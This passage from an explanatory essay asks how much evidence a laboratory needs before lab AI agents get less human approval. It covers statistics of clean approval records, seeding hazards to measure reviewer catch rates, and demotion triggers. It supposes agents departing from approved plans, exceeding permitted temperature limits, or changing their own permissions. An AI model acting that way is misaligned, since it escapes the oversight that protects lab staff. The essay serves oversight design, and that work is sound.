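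Some failures appear only after a run has ended. If a capped waste bottle bursts two days later, the laboratory has to go back and mark the plan as hazardous, or it will count the run as a success.

### What do 50 clean plans prove?

Suppose for now that the reviewer catches every hazard. Let h be the share of the agent's plans that contain one. If the plans are independent, the chance that n of them in a row contain no hazard is (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of h at which such a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

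(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05, so h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 50 clean plans, the limit is about 6 percent.

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) apply the exact formula to programming agents. They work for Pheo, which makes the approval software they describe. They calculate that after ten clean approvals, a common threshold for promotion, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as 25.9 percent. An agent with that failure rate would get ten clean approvals in a row 5 percent of the time. The figure is not the chance that the agent's next action will fail.

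Reporting the limit per call instead of per plan adds no evidence. Fifty plans of 80 calls contain 4,000 calls, so the limit per call is 3/4,000, or 0.075 percent. That is 80 times lower than the limit per plan, but if calls were independent, that rate would still mean a hazard in about 6 percent of plans.

Calls in the same plan aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can affect many of them. Suppose about 6 percent of an agent's plans send 20 of their 80 calls to the wrong bottle. Then 1.5 percent of the agent's calls would be hazardous, which is 20 times the quoted limit of 0.075 percent. Fifty clean plans would be barely enough to rule out that error rate.

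Plans may depend on each other too. If an agent reuses one template and changes only the oxidant, 50 clean plans may be closer to one plan tested 50 times. Taneja and Weber treat their required numbers as minimums for this reason. The plans that count toward a promotion should be as varied as the agent's later work.

How the laboratory chooses which plans to count also matters. In Taneja and Weber's software, an agent needs 59 clean approvals in a row to show a failure rate below 5 percent, and every rejection resets the count to zero. They calculate that an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 5 percent would need 392 approvals on average to reach that streak. They present this as a drawback of the rule, but it also means that an agent that isn't good enough will pass if people wait long enough.

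A laboratory can avoid this by deciding in advance which plans will count and including all of them. It then doesn't have to restart the count after a single hazard. With one hazard in n plans, the upper limit on the hazard rate is about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 percent takes about 470 plans instead of the 300 needed with no hazards.

### When the reviewer misses some hazards

A real reviewer catches only a share of the hazards, d. A hazardous plan then spoils the record only if the reviewer notices the hazard, which happens with probability h × d. If missed hazards leave no trace, the upper limit becomes

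h ≈ 3/(nd)

| Share of hazards the reviewer catches | Upper limit after 50 clean plans | Clean plans needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 300 |
| 40% | 15% | 750 |
| 12.5% | 48% | 2,400 |

The 40 percent is the catch rate assumed earlier for plan review, and the 12.5 percent is the estimate for approving every call. At 12.5 percent, nearly half of the agent's plans could still contain a hazard after 50 clean screens.

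A laboratory that runs one screen a day would need more than six years to accumulate 2,400 clean plans. One that runs 40 a day would need 60 days, but its reviewers would be more rushed and would probably catch fewer problems.

The limit is lower if missed hazards sometimes reveal themselves. Let v be the share of missed hazards that staff notice during or after the run, for example because a bottle gets warm or overflows. The limit is then

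h ≈ 3/(n × (d + (1 − d)v))

If staff notice half of the hazards a reviewer misses, the limit after 50 clean plans falls from 15 to about 9 percent for the better reviewer and from 48 to about 11 percent for the worse one. Looking for incidents therefore helps more when the reviewer is worse.

A laboratory can't assume that it notices half of the mistakes, though. Wastes that could react may sit together for weeks without reacting. In biology, *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems that can ruin a sound experiment, and all of these are easy to miss.

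Temperature sensors in the waste bottles would reveal more hazards. A second chemist could also reread a random sample of finished plans. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends sampling cases that nobody flagged, including the kinds a monitor is likely to miss.

Even if only 1 percent of plans are hazardous, a laboratory that runs 40 screens a day will produce, on average, two hazardous plans every five days. Taneja and Weber suggest starting from the number of failures an operator can accept over a period, such as a quarter, and using it to work out how much evidence the agent must show.

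### Measuring the reviewer

A laboratory can measure what share of hazards its reviewers catch by adding known hazards, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's test, to some of the plans awaiting review and counting how many of those plans the reviewers reject because of the hazard. It can't get this share from approval records alone, because a plan with a missed hazard is recorded as approved, just as a safe plan is.

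*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar test, in which reviewers receive proposals that are wrong but harmless and software blocks each one before it takes effect. The paper also suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. A reviewer who approves an 80-call plan in four seconds probably hasn't read it, but one who takes ten minutes may still miss the waste bottle, so only the seeded hazards measure the catch rate directly.

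Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 30 seeded hazards, an estimated catch rate of 80 percent with a 95 percent interval of about 63 to 91 percent. If they then find no hazards in 50 of the agent's plans, the upper limit on its hazard rate is 7.5 percent if they catch 80 percent of hazards and 9.5 percent if they catch 63 percent. A cautious laboratory would use 9.5 percent.

The seeded hazards have to resemble the ones the laboratory worries about. If half of the 30 were obvious, such as a heater set to 800 °C, the reviewers might have caught all 15 of those but only 9 of the 15 that involved several steps. Their catch rate for hazards like the shared waste bottle would then be 60 percent, with an interval of roughly 36 to 80 percent. Mistakes that chemists corrected in earlier plans are a good source of realistic tests.

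Seeded hazards also have to be rare. With 30 among 60 plans, reviewers would soon expect them and catch more than usual, as the radiologists did when half the mammograms they read showed cancer. At one seeded hazard for every 50 plans, 30 hazards require 1,500 plans, which would take 38 days at 40 screens a day but about four years at one a day. A small laboratory may have to pool its results with others that use the same review screen, or accept a much wider interval.

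Counting the harmless plans that reviewers reject also helps, because someone who rejects every plan will catch every seeded hazard but be no use as a reviewer.

### Testing people without endangering them

A seeded hazard could cause harm if a robot carried it out, so the test plan should exist only on the review screen and never enter the equipment's queue. As a second barrier, the control software can store the hash of each test file and refuse to run any file that matches. Staff should test both barriers with water in the bottles before using a realistic hazard.

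The software should reveal that a request was a test as soon as the reviewer has decided. Otherwise, a chemist who rejects a plan because bottle 2 seems to contain an oxidizer and a solvent might rush to the laboratory to empty the bottle. The software also shouldn't send tests during urgent work. If cells are sitting in trypsin, a fake request could delay approval of the step needed to save them.

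The laboratory also has to remove every test plan from the agent's memory and from its record of approvals. Otherwise, if a reviewer mistakenly approves a plan with a seeded hazard, the plan could end up in the library of validated procedures, and the agent might copy from it later.

Seeding hazards involves some deception, so people should know beforehand that tests will occur and who will see their results, but not when the tests will happen. If people could lose their jobs for missing a seeded hazard, they have a strong incentive to reject anything unusual, and colleagues may warn one another when a test appears. Reporting results for the group as a whole reduces both problems and suits the test's purpose, which is to find out how far to trust the approval record. A laboratory that plans to publish the results may need approval from a research ethics board.

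### From approving calls to approving plans

A laboratory can learn little about an agent's plans from a clean record under action-level approval, because the reviewer judged each command as it came and perhaps nobody relied on the plan. Before switching to plan-level approval, the laboratory needs evidence that the plans list the hazards and that the runs match the plans.

A laboratory can test whether an agent's plans disclose what a reviewer needs to know while people still approve each call. One person reads the plan and records a decision, and someone else approves or refuses the calls during the run. After each refusal, the laboratory checks whether the plan contained the information that led to it. For example, the second person might refuse call 63 because bottle 2 contains solvent. If the plan said only "discard residues", it failed to disclose the hazard, even though nothing went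 wrong. If the reason for a refusal was bubbles, no plan could have disclosed them, and the laboratory needs a sensor or a hold point instead.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests asking reviewers to predict what a change will affect before they see the answer. A chemist could use the plan alone to predict what each waste bottle will contain at the end of the run. If experienced chemists often get this wrong, the plan isn't clear enough for anyone to approve.

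An agent can more easily show that its runs match their plans, because software can compare every call with the approved file. This comparison doesn't depend on the reviewer's catch rate, so 300 runs without an unapproved change put the rate of such changes below about 1 percent. The comparison covers only commands, so it could still miss a partly blocked line.

The record must also include some runs in which the agent had a reason to depart from its plan. If a technician fixed every clogged line during the trial, the agent never had to choose between stopping and using another bottle. Staff can create such faults while running water through the lines and see what the agent does.

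### From approving plans to approving a campaign

Under plan-level approval, a person reads every plan before it runs, whereas under campaign approval the agent sees the latest results and chooses the next experiment itself. Even a long record of approved plans therefore doesn't show how the agent behaves when nobody reads its plans before they run.

The laboratory can again run a trial before it gives up the old approval. Suppose it is considering a campaign limited to certain oxidants, a temperature range and a budget. During the trial, the agent writes each new plan in response to the results, software checks the plan against the proposed limits, and a person still approves it. A plan outside the limits counts against the agent, but the software would have stopped it even without the person's approval. A hazardous plan inside the limits is more serious because, without that approval, nothing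 would have stopped it. The laboratory then needs to change the limits, for example by specifying the waste bottle for each residue.

The limits should not extend beyond what the laboratory has tested. If the campaign allows temperatures from 20 to 80 °C, but every approved plan stayed between 25 and 40 °C, the record provides no evidence about work at 80 °C. The laboratory can either narrow the range or test the extremes under supervision.

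The trial should include surprising results, since these are most likely to make an agent change its plan. Staff could give the agent an invented result with an unusually high yield and see whether it proposes to exceed the permitted temperature. They should also send forbidden requests themselves, with harmless liquids in place, to check that the software blocks them.

Success at one task doesn't show that an agent can handle a wider one. Liu and colleagues say that extending their system to sample preparation would test whether the same safeguards work for a larger part of the experimental cycle. So the agent's record of choosing samples for an analyzer would not by itself justify letting it choose reactions.

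| Clean record under | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action-level approval | The calls a person approved caused no harm that anyone noticed | Whether a reviewer could find the hazards in the plan, and whether the agent keeps to a plan |
| Plan-level approval | The agent carried out reviewed plans without noticeable harm | What the agent plans next when nobody reads it |
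| Campaign approval | The agent worked within these limits without noticeable harm | Other materials, wider ranges and different equipment |

Some approvals should stay however good an agent's record is. Taneja and Weber's software sorts programming actions into 33 classes, and 13 of these, including destructive commands and access to passwords, never become automatic. Their reason is that a clean record doesn't make an unrecoverable action recoverable. In a laboratory, the hold point before a robot discards the only plate of patient samples should stay for the same reason. For the other classes, they suggest that users choose a failure rate they can tolerate, which sets how many clean approvals in a row are needed before a class becomes automatic: 29 for 10 percent, 59 for 5 percent and 149 for 2 percent. If the reviewer catches only 40 percent of failures, each of these numbers should be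 two and a half times as large.

### Why approval of an optimizer lasts longer

A bounded optimizer needs much less of a record because a person can review its whole range in advance. PoLARIS, a self-driving laboratory at North Carolina State University described in *Nature Communications* in May 2026, searches for bright, lead-free crystals called nanoplatelets. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, researchers choose the starting materials and the objective, and the system varies settings such as amounts, temperature and reaction time. Each recipe reacts in a tiny flowing droplet, which the system analyzes before it chooses the next recipe. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours.

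PoLARIS has billions of possible recipes, too many for anyone to check each one. But a chemist can assess the highest temperature, the largest amounts and the longest reaction time, and must also consider whether some combination in between is worse, such as a temperature at which a by-product forms. The materials and equipment stay the same, and the small size of a droplet limits the harm any one reaction can do. A better algorithm would try different recipes from the same range, so the safety review remains valid as long as separate software enforces that range.

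NC State says PoLARIS can also switch to continuously manufacturing the best material. This deserves a separate review because it could produce far more product and waste than a search with single droplets.

The steps a language-model lab agent writes can change, and a new model may write different ones from the same request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that an agent's record describes one model version, one set of prompts and one version of the surrounding software, and that changing any of them means reassessing the agent. Adding a tool also calls for reassessment, because an agent that gains control of a heater can create hazards that were impossible when it could only pipette.

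An agent's record may also stop being good evidence when the type of experiment changes. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy within a domain of tasks, tools, instruments, resources and safety constraints. Hundreds of dye assays without errors would be poor evidence that an agent can run an oxidation safely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar point about software, where hundreds of service restarts are no evidence that an agent can change passwords safely.

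This makes long records hard to build. A laboratory that runs one screen a day needs ten months to collect 300 clean plans, and the model's developer may have withdrawn it by then. Keeping one model version for as long as possible helps. The measured catch rate may still apply after a change of model, since it describes the reviewers and their screen, but only if the new model's hazards are about as easy to spot as the old one's.

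Evidence can go out of date even if nobody changes the agent, because reagents, equipment and users change around it. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) calculates how many fraud decisions a company could automate on the basis of past audits, using different allowances for change over time. With no allowance, the average share was between 67 and 84 percent in three historical data sets. It fell to between 5 and 60 percent with an allowance of 2.5 percent per period, and to zero with 10 percent. In a fourth data set, it stayed above 99 percent throughout. A laboratory has no such data for its agent, so any expiry date it sets for its evidence will be partly a guess.

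In the same study, some of the automated cases are still audited. A laboratory should do this too, because it stops collecting evidence about plans once people stop reviewing them.

### When should an agent lose its freedom?

An agent should lose autonomy more easily than it gains it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for agents that learn from a person's supervision, each skill has its own level of autonomy. Raising that level requires evidence and a recorded human decision, but if the quality of the agent's work on a skill falls, the system automatically lowers that skill by one level. *Soei* (2026) also proposes automatic demotion for programming agents, for example when a model upgrade pushes an error measure past its threshold.

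A laboratory could use triggers like these:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A hazardous plan reaches the equipment, even if no harm follows | Stop similar work, and require plan approval with extra hold points until staff understand the cause |
| The agent departs from an approved plan without a new approval | Require approval of each call for that type of work |
| The agent repeatedly asks for something outside its limits | Suspend the campaign |
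| The laboratory changes the model, prompt, tools or type of experiment | Return to plan approval and start a new record |
| Reviewers catch fewer seeded hazards than before | Recalculate the agent's limit and reduce the reviewers' load |
| The agreed period ends without enough new evidence | Return to the previous level |

The first trigger should include near misses. If a technician happens to empty bottle 2 just before call 63 and so prevents an accident, the plan was still hazardous.

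More approvals don't always improve safety, so the type of approval should depend on how the agent fails. If it writes hazardous plans, replacing plan approval with approval of every call could make matters worse, because reviewers may catch few hazards that way. It's better to keep the plan review and add hold points. Approving each call makes more sense when the agent's plans are sound but it doesn't follow them.

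Tests with seeded hazards can lead a laboratory to demote an agent whose behavior hasn't changed. Suppose the laboratory promoted the agent after 375 clean plans because, at an 80 percent catch rate, that record put its hazard rate below 1 percent. If later tests suggest that reviewers were catching only 40 percent of hazards all along, the same record only puts the rate below 2 percent.

### Why PegasusAI Studio still asks

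The developers of PegasusAI Studio have held back from full autonomy because they lack this kind of record. The system lets programming agents write, run and repair large scientific computations on shared computers. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", it can make changes itself but needs confirmation for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

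Under the default setting, "approve", the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's own project without asking. It must ask before it writes elsewhere, partly because it could otherwise change its own permissions. It must also ask before it submits any computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

Thareja and colleagues have not moved any class of actions to autopilot. They say this would require evidence that the agent can perform the action reliably without human correction. Their example of an action that might qualify is resubmitting a computation after a repair.

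In one encouraging case, an agent was helping to reconstruct the Event Horizon Telescope's black-hole images. After two runs failed, it found that three software packages were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the computation. All 55 jobs in the third run succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. But the agent's developers chose the case studies themselves, and most users so far have been those developers and their collaborators, who know the software well.

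To collect better evidence, the system records every failed run, including whether the user asked the agent for help, whether the user tried again and how the new run ended. It then asks whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. At the time of writing, the team had collected no answers for evaluation.

The answers will still reflect both the agent and its users, because a person approves each submission. If users often correct the agent's repair before they approve it, a successful run is weak evidence of what the agent would have done alone. Even so, failure is easier to study here than in a wet laboratory, since a failed computation usually wastes only time and can be run again.

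### What do autonomy scales require?

Published autonomy scales for laboratories mostly describe what a system can do, so reaching a high level is not a reason to remove approvals. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) places a system at level 4 if it chooses and runs experiments within a predefined safe domain and uses the results to choose the next ones. At level 5, it can also rewrite its plans and recover from failures with little human help, still under safety and access controls. The paper requires systems to demonstrate their authority to act, use of feedback, recovery from failures and constraints, and does not accept a plan written by a language model as sufficient.

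*Molecular LLM Agents* requires less evidence. To reach its level 3, an agent must write or adapt an experimental procedure and use physical feedback, but a single episode can qualify. That may be reasonable for classifying research systems, but it is weak evidence of safety, because one run without a hazard is consistent with a hazard rate as high as 95 percent. The paper distinguishes autonomy from competence and suggests evaluating safety separately. It also rejects the number of tool calls as a measure of autonomy. It places AutoLabs, which requires a person to verify each procedure before the robot runs it, at level 2.

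*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) proposes a scale of autonomy for large shared research facilities but advises against using the highest level there. It describes full autonomy as a goal for laboratories that own their equipment but an unacceptable risk for national facilities, where experiments vary widely and failures are expensive. It recommends levels 3 and 4 instead, and level 4 keeps some supervision. The right level therefore depends on how capable the agent is and how expensive a failure would be.

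An autonomy scale can also misstate how much supervision an agent gets. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a level at which the user acts only as an approver, but leaves open how to prevent rubber-stamping. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than official policy specifies. By that standard, a laboratory whose chemist approves all 80 calls without reading them has already given its agent more autonomy, without asking for any evidence that the agent is ready for it.
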